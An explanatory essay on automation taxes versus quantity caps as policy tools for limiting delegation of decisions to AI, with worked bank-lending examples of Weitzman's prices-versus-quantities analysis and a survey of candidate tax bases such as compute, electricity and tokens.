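# Automation taxes and quantity caps as ways to limit delegation to AI

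## What do a tax and a cap on delegation each control?

An automation tax and a cap on delegation are two ways for a government to limit how much work and how many decisions people hand over to AI systems. The tax makes delegation more expensive and lets each firm choose how much to delegate, while the cap sets the permitted amount by law. Economists have long compared the two approaches in other fields, especially pollution. The comparison is known as "prices versus quantities", after the title of a 1974 article by the economist Martin Weitzman. Weitzman asked whether a central authority does better to order an amount or to set a price and let people respond out of self-interest. He observed that Western economists tend to prefer prices and most other people tend to prefer direct limits, and he found no general reason for either preference.

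Delegation here means letting an AI system make decisions or do work that a person would otherwise handle, and d is the amount of delegation. Many people who want to limit d worry about jobs or public revenue. Others worry about human control, meaning people's practical ability to notice, change and reverse what AI systems decide on their behalf. Delegation and control can change independently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic AI risks, notes in passing that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to alter the goals and the rules. For example, a company that lets software route its delivery vans gives up little control if a dispatcher can still overrule the software.

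### Loans, job applications and code

A bank that once had employees read every loan application can let a model approve or refuse them instead. Upstart, an American company that supplies lenders with AI for this purpose, says more than 90% of its loans go through with no human intervention on its side.

A tax or a cap that counted only formal decisions would miss the kind of delegation at issue in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave banks a score for each loan applicant, and a bank employee made the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether the score was already an automated decision under EU data protection law. The German court that referred the case had said that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, the European judges relied on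 that description and treated the score itself as the decision. The bank had formally delegated nothing, but in practice a low score settled the matter. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, applies this distinction to AI.

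Similarly, an employer with a thousand applicants saves recruiters' time by letting a model reject most of them before a recruiter opens a file. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists wrongful exclusion in hiring among the harms that automated decisions impose on outsiders. The rejected applicant has to discover the error and appeal it, and a single error is hard to trace to a particular system. To notice that the model was rejecting good candidates, someone would have to read the discarded files, which is the work the employer wanted to avoid.

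The third case is a fleet of coding agents, AI systems that write and change software by themselves. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites reports that one senior engineer can produce as much as a team of five by using Devin, a Cognition agent deployed at Goldman Sachs and Infosys. If the engineer reads every change, the firm has delegated only the writing of the software, but if she approves changes unread because there are too many, it has also delegated the judgement about whether to accept them.

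### Why a firm may delegate too much

The private value of delegation is what a firm gains from one more unit of it, or loses if the law forbids that unit. External harm is the harm to others, here mainly the loss of human control. A firm that considers only its own profit keeps delegating until the private value reaches zero, however large the external harm.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas analyze a different harm, the consumer spending lost when firms lay off workers. In their model, N identical firms each choose what share of tasks to automate. Each automated task saves the firm an amount s but removes an amount ℓ of demand. All N firms share that loss equally, so the firm that automates bears only ℓ/N. If k is the rate at which tasks get harder to automate, each firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k, although the firms' combined profit would be highest at (s − ℓ)/k. (Both formulas hold when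 the resulting share is between 0 and 1.) For illustration, if AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, 30% of lost wages are replaced, and the number of firms is very large, then firms automate twice as much as would maximize their combined profit. Firms that foresee the lost demand still automate this much, because it is each firm's best choice whatever its rivals do.

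The result only partly carries over to human control. A monopolist in the model stops automating at the right point because it bears the whole loss of demand. A monopoly lender would lack this reason to stop delegating, since much of the lost control belongs to its applicants and the wider public. Competition makes matters worse if careful firms lose business to careless ones. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen to companies that maintain strict human oversight (*Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly describes control slipping away through small decisions that each save some time or money.

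The evidence for these arguments about incentives is mostly expert opinion. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists over three rounds in late 2025. The panel rated AI users and the affected public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of 24 risks, and assigned most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues interpret the answers as consistent with a market in which a developer that slows down for safety loses ground to competitors, while everyone shares the benefit. This interpretation is about companies that build AI. It applies less directly to a bank or an employer that only uses AI, though the gain is still private and the loss is still shared.

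### One limit, set in two ways

An automation tax here means any charge that makes delegation more expensive, whether on robots, computing power or AI use. Withdrawing a tax credit also counts. A cap is a legal limit on how much a firm, a sector or a whole economy may delegate.

Suppose a bank delegates d percent of the loan applications it receives in a year to AI. In this invented example, the private value of delegating the next percentage point is 100 − d, in thousands of dollars. The first point is worth about $100,000, because the bank starts with the applications where a model saves most, and the last is worth almost nothing. Without a tax or a cap, the bank delegates every application, so d = 100.

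Now the government taxes delegation at $40,000 per percentage point. The bank delegates until the value of another point, 100 − d in thousands of dollars, falls to 40, at d = 60. A cap of 60 sets the same amount directly. Under the cap, the bank would pay up to $40,000, the same as the tax, for permission to delegate one more point. If the government issued the cap as tradable permits, which are rights to delegate one point that the holder may sell, the price of each would be $40,000.

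Either way, the bank forgoes the points between 60 and 100, which are worth $800,000 to it in total. Whether the limit is worth that loss depends on the external harm. If every delegated point does $40,000 of harm to others, the limit prevents $1.6 million of harm, and 60 is the best stopping place because each point beyond it does more harm than it brings the bank, while each point below it does less. A tax equal to the external harm of one more unit is called a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou, who made the case for such taxes in 1920.

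Weitzman put the general point in terms of a good of which society wants more, so that pollution enters his equations as clean air. The good in the bank's case is the share of decisions that stays with people, q = 100 − d. Producing q costs C(q) and yields benefits B(q), and the best amount q* is the one at which the next unit costs exactly what it is worth:

B′(q*) = C′(q*) = p*

Keeping one more point with people costs the bank 100 − d, or q, and saves others 40. The two are equal when q is 40, so q* and the right price p* are both 40, and d is again 60. A regulator who knows both curves can order q* or announce p* and get the same outcome.

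The tax raises $2.4 million a year. A cap would raise the same amount if the government auctioned the permits, but raises nothing if it gives them away. Stavins (2019), in *The Future of U.S. Carbon-Pricing Policy*, finds the same symmetry between carbon taxes and carbon permits, and concludes that the details of a scheme may matter more than the choice between the two.

When several firms value delegation differently, a uniform cap is equivalent to a tax only if the firms can trade permits. Suppose a second bank of the same size has less use for AI, with a private value of 60 − d. Under the tax of 40, the first bank delegates 60% and the second 20%. A cap of 40% on each bank allows the same total, but it stops the first bank from delegating points worth $40,000 to $60,000 each, while the second delegates points worth only $20,000 to $40,000 each. Compared with the tax, the banks together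 lose $400,000 in private value. If they can trade permits, the second bank sells 20 points to the first, and each delegates as much as it did under the tax. Trading is an improvement only if a delegated loan does equal harm at either bank.

A tax fixes the price of delegating but not the amount, while a cap does the reverse. Suppose a better model raises the first bank's private value to 120 − d. With the tax still at 40, the bank increases its delegation from 60% to 80%. With the cap still at 60, it stays at 60%, and the value of permission to delegate one more point rises from $40,000 to $60,000.

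A cap leaves the price of delegation uncertain, which makes it harder for firms to plan. Aldy and Armitage, in *The Cost-Effectiveness Implications of Carbon Price Certainty*, note that a company knows the carbon price under a tax but has to guess future permit prices under a cap. In their simulations of American climate policy, this uncertainty can raise the cost of a given cut in emissions by 20%. The problem arises with irreversible investments, and a bank deciding whether to disband its loan department would face a similar problem under a cap on delegation. A tax instead leaves the amount of delegation uncertain, which is a burden on everyone else. Faivre and Cen record the standard objection that firms may treat a tax as a fee and carry on as long as paying it is profitable.

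### Two things a regulator may not know

Unlike the regulator in the example, real regulators don't know either the private value or the external harm well. The phrase "the costs of delegation" also tends to blur the distinction between the two.

Cost uncertainty means the regulator does not know how much delegation is worth to firms, and so does not know what a limit will cost them. The bank has a fair idea of how many hours the model saves and whether it picks better borrowers than the staff did. The regulator has to ask, and Weitzman noted that producers have an incentive to distort what they report while planning is still under way. He added that even the engineers closest to production cannot say in advance which method will be cheapest.

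Harm uncertainty is uncertainty about how much society loses when firms do not limit their delegation to AI. No company's accounts show this loss. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts' estimates ranged from substantial harm to catastrophe, which suggests more doubt about the size of the damage than about whether it will come. Kang (2026), also titled *Prices vs. Quantities*, quotes the economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates, who warned in 1971, writing about externalities in general, that a Pigouvian tax should equal the marginal damage but that a reasonable estimate of that damage in money is usually hard to obtain. The ability to contest a refused loan, or to take a faulty system out of service, has no market price on which to base such an estimate.

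Weitzman gave uncertainty about costs and uncertainty about benefits separate random terms and assumed that the two were independent. In his example of air pollution, the cost of cleaning up depends on technology and the benefit depends partly on the weather. Independence is less plausible for AI, where one improvement in a model could both raise a firm's gain from delegating and make its staff less able to check the results. The distinction still matters because the two kinds of uncertainty can support opposite policies. Someone who calls the costs of delegation uncertain may mean that a limit could be ruinous for firms, or that having no limit could be ruinous for the public. In Weitzman's analysis, whether a tax or a cap leads to the smaller error depends on how steeply the private value and the external harm change with the amount of delegation.

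### Jobs, revenue and control

Limits on delegation can serve at least three aims: protecting jobs, raising public revenue and preserving human control. Faivre and Cen argue that a government must choose the aim of an AI tax before designing it, and the bank example shows why. With a private value of 100 − d, a tax of 20 and a tax of 80 each raise $1.6 million. A finance ministry that cared only about revenue would be indifferent between them, but the bank delegates 80% of its decisions under the lower tax and 20% under the higher. Revenue peaks at a tax of 50. If the external harm were 90, the right tax for control would also be 90, and it would raise only $900,000 because the bank would have stopped most of its delegation.

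Some taxes raise money without affecting delegation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that in their model a tax on capital income leaves the rate of automation unchanged, because it takes a share of the profit without changing which tasks are worth automating. In a position paper, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a percentage tax on tokens, the units of text that AI companies use to measure and bill the use of their models. They list the gradual disempowerment of citizens among the risks the tax should reduce. But to avoid discouraging investment, they would tax only final consumption and exempt sales between businesses. Lenders, employers and software firms would therefore pay no tax on the AI services they buy for their own decisions. The tax might fund public services well, but it would do little to slow delegation inside firms.

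Job losses and loss of control also don't always occur together. A tax on each replaced worker would apply to a warehouse robot that carries boxes, although little control is at stake. It would not apply to a fraud model that freezes customers' accounts at a new bank that never employed anyone to do the task. A rule that people must sign off 40% of loans would keep some loan officers employed, but applicants would gain hardly any control if the officers followed the score as the bank did in the SCHUFA case. Faivre and Cen also doubt that taxes suit violations of rights such as discrimination. An employer whose screen wrongly excludes a group of applicants could pay the tax in full and go on excluding them.

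## Why does uncertainty make a tax and a cap differ?

The tax of $40,000 and the cap of 60% gave the same result because the regulator knew what delegation was worth to the bank. In practice, a regulator has to set the tax or cap from an estimate of that value and learns only later, if at all, whether the estimate was right. If it was wrong, either instrument can lead the bank to delegate too much or too little. "Prices vs. Quantities" (Weitzman, 1974) analyzes which instrument's mistake does society less harm.

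### One number, chosen in advance

In Weitzman's model, a planner sets either a single price or a single quantity, which applies to everyone until the next revision. Neither will be exactly right, so Weitzman asked which comes closer on average.

Weitzman first dismissed two common arguments for prices. One is that a price gets the work done by whoever can do it most cheaply. That is true, but it matters little if the total is wrong. He imagined an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering each airline and military branch to send a few planes would be wasteful, since some could spare them more easily than others. But if the government offered a price per flight instead, too few planes might come, which would be disastrous. The other argument is that prices require less information. He replied that finding the right price takes the same knowledge as finding the right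 quantity. He added that companies almost never run their own departments by internal prices, although nothing stops them. Ford and General Motors had tried it about a decade earlier and gone back to ordinary planning.

### The bank with an unknown gain

Suppose the private value of the next percentage point of delegation, in thousands of dollars, is

40 + θ − b(d − 60)

Here θ is the part the regulator doesn't know, and it has mean zero and variance σ². If AI is more useful for judging loans than the regulator expected, θ is positive. The slope b is how fast the private value falls as the bank delegates more. With b = 1, the expression simplifies to 100 + θ − d, which is the earlier example with θ added.

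The external harm done by the next point is

40 + m(d − 60)

where m measures how fast the harm rises with delegation. In the earlier example every point did the same harm, so m was zero.

On average, private value and harm are both 40 at d = 60, so the best cap is 60. The best single tax rate is 40, because with straight-line curves any other rate moves average delegation away from 60 with no offsetting benefit. The two instruments therefore have the same target, and their results differ only when θ is not zero.

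Under the tax, the bank delegates until the next point is worth exactly 40 to it:

40 + θ − b(d − 60) = 40, so d = 60 + θ/b

Write x for θ/b, the number of points by which the bank departs from 60. On each of those points, society gains the private value and loses the external harm. The tax payment itself cancels out, because it only moves money from the bank to the government. Adding up private value minus harm from 60 to 60 + x gives the tax's advantage over the cap for a particular θ:

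θx − (b + m)x²/2

Replacing x with θ/b turns this into θ²(b − m)/(2b²). The regulator doesn't know θ, but the average of θ² is σ² by definition. So the expected advantage of the tax is

σ²(b − m)/(2b²)

This is Weitzman's central result, applied to delegation. The tax is better if the private value changes faster than the harm (b > m), and the cap is better if the harm changes faster. The amount of cost uncertainty, σ², affects only how much the choice matters. If σ² is zero, the two instruments are equivalent again.

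Now let b = 1 and let θ be either +20 or −20 with equal probability, so σ² is 400. Under the tax of 40, the bank delegates 80% of its decisions when θ is +20 and 40% when θ is −20. Under the cap, it delegates 60% in both cases.

Suppose θ = +20 and the harm slope is m = 0.5. The bank delegates 20 points more under the tax than under the cap. The value of each extra point to the bank falls from $60,000 to $40,000 over that range, for a total of $1 million. The harm from each point rises from $40,000 to $50,000, for a total of $900,000, so society is $100,000 better off under the tax. When θ = −20, the bank delegates 20 points fewer under the tax than the cap would allow. The bank gives up $600,000 of value and others avoid $700,000 of harm, so the tax is again better by $100,000.

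With m = 2, the harm rises much faster. When θ is +20, the same 20 extra points bring the bank $1 million, but the harm per point climbs from $40,000 to $80,000 and totals $1.2 million. When θ is −20, the bank gives up $600,000 of value and spares others only $400,000 of harm. The cap is better by $200,000 in both cases.

### Why the steeper curve decides

A regulator who could see θ would want the bank to delegate more when delegation becomes more valuable. The increase should be smaller than under a flat tax if each further point of delegation does more harm than the last. The ideal change in delegation is θ/(b + m). The bank changes delegation by θ/b under the tax, which is too much whenever m is positive, and by zero under the cap, which is too little. The tax comes closer to the ideal if m is less than b.

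The table compares both instruments with that ideal for b = 1 and θ = ±20. Losses are in thousands of dollars.

| Harm slope m | Ideal d when θ is +20 or −20 | Loss under the tax | Loss under the cap | Advantage of the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 or 40 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 73.3 or 46.7 | 33 | 133 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 or 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 66.7 or 53.3 | 267 | 67 | −200 |

If every point of delegation does the same harm, a tax equal to that harm leads the bank to choose exactly the right amount, because the bank knows its own gains. If harm rises steeply, only a narrow range of amounts is acceptable, so a cap is safer than a tax, which lets the amount move with the bank's profits.

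The slope of the private value also affects how much the choice between a tax and a cap matters. Suppose b is 4 instead of 1, because a model suits one group of the bank's loans very well and few of the others. The same shock then changes delegation by only 5 points under the tax. With a harm slope of 2, the tax is better by $25,000, whereas with b = 1 the cap was better by $200,000. At very high values of b the two instruments barely differ, and Weitzman thought that other considerations, such as politics, should then decide between them.

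The opposite case, in which the bank's applications are much alike, is more worrying, because a model that is worth using on one of them is worth using on nearly all of them. The private value is then almost flat, and a slight error in the tax could move the bank from delegating very little to delegating nearly everything. Weitzman concluded that prices can be a disastrous choice "far more often than quantities can". For a given b, the tax's advantage is never more than σ²/(2b), or $200,000 in the example, as long as harm does not fall with delegation. The cap's advantage has no such limit as m increases. *Price vs Quantity*, a set of lecture slides by Bourany (2023), goes further and describes quantities as better in most cases. The formula shows that wrongly choosing a tax can lose more than wrongly choosing a cap, but it doesn't show that caps are better in most cases, since its sign depends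 only on which slope is larger.

Uncertainty about b gives the cap some further help. Weitzman let the strength of the producer's response to a price vary at random as well. If δ² is the variance of that response relative to its average, the advantage of the tax becomes

σ²(b − m(1 + δ²))/(2b²)

With slopes of b = 1 and m = 0.9 and a known response, the tax is better by $20,000. If the response is uncertain, with δ² = 0.25, the cap is better by $25,000. A regulator who knows little about how firms will react to an automation tax therefore has a reason to favor a cap, though in this example uncertainty makes the cap better only because the two slopes are nearly equal.

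### Why uncertainty about harm drops out

The formula includes the variance of the private value but not that of the harm, even if the harm is less certain. We can see why by adding an unknown amount η, which averages zero like θ, to the harm of every delegated point.

The bank doesn't pay η and may not know about it, so its choice under the tax is still 60 + θ/b. If η is +30, every delegated point does $30,000 more harm than the regulator thought. Compared with 60%, that makes the bank's choice of 80% when θ is +20 worse than expected, but its choice of 40% when θ is −20 better than expected. If both values of θ are equally likely whatever η is, the two effects cancel. Average delegation is then 60% under either instrument, so the expected damage from misjudging the harm is the same.

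Uncertainty about harm still matters. A regulator who underestimates the average harm sets the tax too low and the cap too high, and both mistakes may be serious. But such a mistake gives no reason to prefer one instrument over the other. If the regulator is unsure how steeply the harm rises, only the average value of m affects the comparison, provided that m is unrelated to the bank's gains. The whole argument fails if η and θ tend to rise together. That possibility favors the cap, and it matters a good deal for AI.

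### Several banks and one supplier

A tax has a further advantage when it applies to many firms whose gains differ for unrelated reasons. Replace the single bank with ten banks, each a tenth of its size, and give each one its own independent θ. The total harm still depends on total delegation, with m = 2. Under the tax, some banks delegate more than expected and others less, so the total stays much closer to 60. Weitzman's formula for this case divides m by the number of firms:

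σ²(b − m/n)/(2b²)

With ten banks (n = 10), the tax is better by $160,000 than giving each bank its own fixed quota, whereas for the single bank the cap is better than the tax by $200,000.

Letting the ten banks trade permits would again remove the waste of fixed quotas. The cap would recover $180,000 of lost value and end up $20,000 ahead of the tax. The slopes again determine which policy does better, but the difference between the policies is smaller because ten independent surprises partly offset each other.

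Swings in delegation at different banks offset each other only if they are independent. Weitzman expected firms with similar technology to have closely related costs, and in the extreme case a whole industry behaves like a single producer. Banks that license the same few models would be close to that extreme. An improved model would raise the private value of delegation at all of them at once, so total delegation under a tax would swing almost as widely as it does at a single bank.

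A regulator can also use both instruments at once. Weitzman described a planner who regulates the catch from a large lake and a small pond. Fishing costs are nearly flat in the lake and rise quickly in the pond, so the planner sets a quota for the lake and a price for the pond. If the uncertainties are unrelated, the planner can choose the instrument for each separately. A government could likewise cap delegation in lending and tax it in software development, if the slopes in the two sectors differed enough.

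### What the theorem takes for granted

The derivation treats both curves as straight lines. Weitzman defended this as an approximation when uncertainty is small enough to keep the outcome near the target. Paulson-Gjerde and Grossman, in *Implications of nonlinearity in environmental instrument choice*, tested curved functions and found his conclusions largely correct. Their finding supports the approximation for smooth curves, but less so for a harm that jumps at some level of delegation, which a single average slope would describe poorly.

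A cap also differs slightly from Weitzman's quantity order, because it sets a maximum, while his planner orders an exact amount. This makes no difference in the example, because even when θ is −20 the bank wants to delegate 80%, which is above the cap. But if θ were −50, the bank would choose to delegate only 50%, and the cap would have no effect. When θ can fall that far, the formula slightly understates the case for a cap.

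The model also covers a single period, so the regulator cannot revise the tax or the cap once θ is known. Weitzman acknowledged that the comparison would be pointless if planners could adjust continually and firms responded at once. How long a mistake lasts therefore matters as much as its size. He also mentioned that the choice between a price and a quantity may depend on who can revise each one. If an agency can change a price but only the legislature can change a quantity, the price is more flexible but also more exposed to special interests.

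Finally, the formula assumes that everyone complies and that the regulator can measure what firms do. Weitzman gave the example of pollution that seeps into the ground from open-pit mines. Measuring the amount is nearly impossible, so a charge per unit would be unworkable, but an inspector can easily check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. He considered his formula a benchmark to weigh against practical matters like this. *Regulation by prices, quantities, or both* (Hepburn 2006) likewise treats efficiency under uncertainty as one criterion among several, along with implementation, political economy and the trade-off between credible commitment and flexibility.

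### A tax that rises with the harm

The best-known objection to the theorem comes from Kaplow and Shavell (2002). In *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, they point out that Weitzman's tax has the same rate for every unit even when the harm per unit is rising, and they see no good reason for this restriction. The state could publish a schedule in which the rate for each unit equals the harm done by that unit, and firms could look up what they owe, as people already do with a progressive income tax.

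For the bank with m = 2, the tax on the next point of delegation would be $40,000 at 60%, $50,000 at 65% and $60,000 at 70%. When θ is +20, the bank stops at 66.7%, where the next point is worth $53,300 to it, the same as the tax. When θ is −20, it stops at 53.3%. Both levels are the ideal amounts in the table. The schedule does better than the cap by $67,000 and the flat tax by $267,000, and the regulator never has to find out θ.

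The schedule also requires less knowledge than a cap or a flat tax. The regulator can write it from the harm curve alone, but to choose a cap of 60% or a flat tax of 40, the regulator must also know what delegation is worth to the bank on average. If the bank's gains change later, the bank adjusts its choice without any new legislation. A cap is a crude version of the schedule, in which the tax is zero up to 60% and infinitely high beyond it.

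Kaplow and Shavell also reject what they call the folklore that quantity limits protect better when the harm is uncertain. In that case, the state should set the tax schedule equal to the expected harm. In their proof, a well-meaning dictator who can see the firm's costs but not the true harm would minimize those costs plus the expected harm. A firm that pays a tax equal to the expected harm minimizes the same sum, so it makes the same choice. No policy can do better without more information about the harm.

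Kaplow and Shavell prefer even a flat tax to a cap if the state can revise the tax. Suppose the regulator sets the tax at $40,000 and sees the bank delegate 80%. The regulator can infer that θ is +20 and, with m = 2, raise the rate to $53,300. Under an ordinary cap, the regulator sees the bank at 60% and learns almost nothing about θ. This is a fair argument against leaving a cap unchanged for years, but it has two weaknesses. As Kaplow and Shavell concede, a bank that expects the regulator to make this inference may delegate less at first to keep the future rate low. Tradable permits also reveal θ through their price. If they trade at $60,000 when the regulator expected $40,000, θ is again +20, and the regulator can issue more permits.

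Weitzman anticipated the main objection. He wrote that there was no good theoretical reason to consider only a single price and a single quantity, and mentioned a full schedule of expected benefits as an alternative. He left such schedules out because he assumed complicated instructions are hard to draw up and follow. Kaplow and Shavell answer that a tax table is not very complicated, which is persuasive for a single firm.

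Kaplow and Shavell's case for a tax is weaker when many firms jointly cause the harm. If the harm from one bank's next delegated loan depends on how much all the other banks have delegated, the bank's tax rate must also depend on their decisions, which it doesn't know when it makes its own. Weitzman gave this as a reason why a planner cannot simply hand each producer the benefit curve. Kaplow and Shavell accept that their tax no longer gives a perfect result in this case. They suggest that the state could calculate the rate at the end of each period, and that firms would learn to predict it as they do the prices of their supplies.

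They also describe permits with different fees, each equal to the harm from one successive unit. In the example with m = 2, the permit for the 60th point would carry a fee of about $40,000 and the permit for the 65th about $50,000. Banks would use the cheaper permits first and stop when the next fee was more than the point was worth to them. This gives the benefits of the rising tax, but banks don't have to guess what the others will do.

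Which version applies to human control depends on where the loss occurs. If a bank's delegation mainly affects its own applicants, each bank can have its own schedule. If the main danger is that a whole industry loses the people who could take over from its AI systems, the harm depends on the industry's total delegation. Either way, someone has to estimate the expected harm at every level of delegation, and nobody has done this for lost control. The proposals discussed so far are much simpler. A flat percentage on tokens, for example, is the kind of tax Weitzman had in mind, so his comparison still applies to it.

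### When nobody knows who does the harm

Kang gives a newer reply to Kaplow and Shavell. His regulator may use any tax schedule, however complicated, and knows how demand is distributed across firms or consumers and how much harm a unit does on average. But the regulator doesn't know whether the heaviest users do more or less harm per unit than others. Kang assumes the regulator wants the policy with the best worst-case result, and proves that for harmful activities this policy is a simple ceiling on each user's quantity. Users who would stay below the ceiling anyway pay no tax and don't change their behavior.

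Suppose that a delegated point does $40,000 of harm on average across the two banks from the earlier example, whose private values are 100 − d and 60 − d. The choice is again between a tax of 40, under which they delegate 60% and 20%, and a ceiling of 40% on each. If both banks do equal harm per point, the tax is better, giving society a net gain of $2 million compared with $1.6 million under the ceiling.

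But the first bank might cause all of the harm, at $80,000 per point. Under the tax, it would still delegate three times as much as the second bank, and the net gain would fall to $400,000. Under the ceiling, the net gain would remain $1.6 million, because both banks delegate the same amount and it doesn't matter which one causes the harm. A more elaborate tax schedule can't solve the problem, because each bank chooses its amount according to its own profit. Two banks with the same private value would make the same choice under any schedule, even if one did far more harm. Tradable permits wouldn't help either, because trading would return the banks to 60% and 20%.

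The result reverses if the regulator knows that heavier users tend to do less harm per unit. The worst remaining possibility is that all users do equal harm per unit, and Kang shows that the best policy is then a flat tax equal to the average harm. Firms that delegate more to AI could do either more or less harm per unit. A bank that delegates most of its lending may have invested more in monitoring its models, or it may have fewer people left who could spot an error. Kang cites evidence from other fields that a few heavy users can account for much of an activity. In the United States, for example, 8% of drinkers consume about half of all alcoholic drinks.

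In a supplement, Kang applies the same approach to Weitzman's original problem, with one industry whose costs are uncertain. The regulator knows the distribution of those costs and the average harm, but not how costs and harm are related. Here a fixed quantity has a better worst case than every possible tax schedule. The single bank with θ = ±20 shows how the relationship matters, even if the harm of a point is the same at every level of delegation, which is the most favorable case for a tax. If harm and private value are unrelated, the tax is better than the cap by $200,000. If instead each point does $80,000 of harm when θ is +20 and none when θ is −20, the average harm is still $40,000, but the cap is better by $600,000 because under the tax the bank delegates most when delegation is most harmful.

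That assumption is extreme, and a regulator who guards against it gives up $200,000 if it is false. With a milder link, such as $50,000 of harm when θ is +20 and $30,000 when it is −20, the tax and the cap perform equally well. Kang limits the result to regulators who have little information and care about the worst case. He also shows that for beneficial activities such as vaccination, a regulator who knows upper and lower bounds on the benefit per unit should generally use a subsidy with two rates. The argument for a strict quantity rule is therefore strongest when the harm per unit could be almost anything.

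## What would an automation tax be charged on?

In the bank example, the government taxed each percentage point of loan applications that the bank handed to a model. A real tax office doesn't have that figure. If the bank had to report it, the bank would have a strong incentive to describe the model as an adviser to its staff. Legislators and economists have therefore looked for something else to tax that somebody already records and that rises and falls with delegation.

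*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a survey from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, lists ten taxes on data centers, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and products, and five general tax reforms. Ramzanali calls the remaining four automation taxes and names employers as the payers. The table compares the main candidates.

| Tax base | Who pays | What the tax office measures | Easiest way to avoid the tax |
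|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced worker's taxes | Employer | Tax formerly due on the worker's wage | Let staff leave and don't replace them |
| Robot or software purchase | Buyer | Purchase price | Rent the system |
| Withdrawn tax breaks | Owner of the equipment or data center | Deductions and credits | Invest abroad |
| Computing power or electricity | Data center operator | Calculations or kilowatt-hours | Run the model in another country |
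| Tokens | AI company, which may pass on the cost | Tokens on customers' bills | Run a free model on one's own computers |
| AI company revenue | AI company, which may pass on the cost | Sales of AI services | Bundle AI with other products |

### The displaced worker and the robot

The best-known early proposals tied the tax to the employee who used to do the job. Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, wrote a draft report on robotics in 2016. She suggested that companies disclose how many smart robots they used, how much they saved in social security contributions by using robots instead of staff, and how much of their revenue came from robotics and AI. Any of these figures could have served as a tax base. In February 2017 the Parliament adopted her report but rejected a robot tax.

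The same month, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told Delaney (2017, *Bill Gates*) that governments should tax companies' use of robots. Windows Central's *Bill Gates says robots that take your job should pay taxes too* quotes his example of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work and pays tax on that income. Gates wanted a robot that took over the job to be taxed at a similar level. In the United States, payroll taxes on a $50,000 wage come to $7,650 a year, counting the employer's and employee's shares but not income tax.

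That figure is easy to find in the year of the replacement. Ten years later, nobody knows what the worker would have earned or whether the job would still exist. The tax also captures delegation only when a model or a robot replaces someone on the payroll. A bank that gives its loan officers' files to a model as they retire eventually delegates as much as a bank that dismisses them all in a week, but only the dismissals are easy to see. Irwin and colleagues rate a levy on automation layoffs as hard to audit.

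A tax on the machine avoids the question of who would have done the work, but it requires a definition of the machine. "What counts as one robot?" asks Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). An inspector can count mechanical arms in a factory, but a lender's model is a file that can run as one copy or a thousand. The purchase price also has little to do with how much the lender delegates, since the same software may decide 5% of applications or all of them. If the lender rents the model from a supplier, there is no purchase to tax.

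### Withdrawing tax breaks

Gates returned to the subject in August 2026, complaining that an employer pays payroll tax on a new hire but can usually deduct the price of a robot right away (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*). If the tax system already favors machines, a government can make delegation more expensive by removing that advantage. South Korea's cut to its automation tax credit was a measure of this kind.

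US Senators Mark Warner, in a July 2026 bill, and Ron Wyden, in an August white paper, both propose denying AI data centers bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year of purchase (Leddy, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*). According to the Tax Foundation, a think tank, Senator Bernie Sanders would end full deductions for equipment more generally and add excise taxes on automating technology.

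A company that loses bonus depreciation loses only part of the deduction's value, because it still gets the deduction later. Suppose it pays the 21% federal corporate tax and buys a machine for $1 million. Deducting the full price immediately saves it $210,000 in tax. If it must spread the deduction over five equal yearly installments, starting immediately, the savings are worth about $181,000 today at an interest rate of 8%. Losing the immediate deduction is therefore equivalent to a 2.9% tax on the machine. The company bears this cost once, however many decisions the machine later takes over.

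The Warner and Wyden proposals would also affect the bank that uses the model only indirectly, by raising the cost of building data centers in the United States. Investors may build abroad instead, as the Tax Foundation economists whom Leddy cites warn, and American banks can still use foreign data centers.

### Computing power and electricity

A tax on computing power tracks use more closely than a tax on equipment, because no tax is due while a machine is idle. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, supports a computing tax. The Cato Institute (2026) quotes the economist Simon Johnson, who calls it "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation".

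The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Irwin and colleagues accept that FLOPs may be easier to audit than tokens, but object that the number needed for a task keeps changing. If a company improves its model to write the same website code with half the operations, the tax on that work falls by half, even though the customer has delegated just as much. A FLOP tax that covered training would also charge for months of computing before the model had made a decision for anyone.

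A tax on metered electricity would be simpler still. Representative Andrea Salinas proposes charging data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity one cent per kilowatt-hour. According to Leddy, Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion taxed kilowatt-hours. The money could go to public lands, affordable housing and hazardous waste cleanup. The tax would do very little to limit delegation. If a model used 10 watt-hours to assess a loan application, the charge would be a hundredth of a cent. The tax would also apply at the same rate to data centers that stream films.

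### Tokens

AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers, and the count rises as customers hand over more work. Irwin and colleagues would add a percentage to the bill. At 10%, an AI company would owe ten cents on each dollar's worth of tokens. Tom Steyer, a 2026 candidate for governor of California, instead proposed a fixed amount for each unit of data, which Common Dreams' *California Gov. Hopeful Steyer Proposes Fund to Guarantee Jobs for Workers* gives as "a fraction of a cent".

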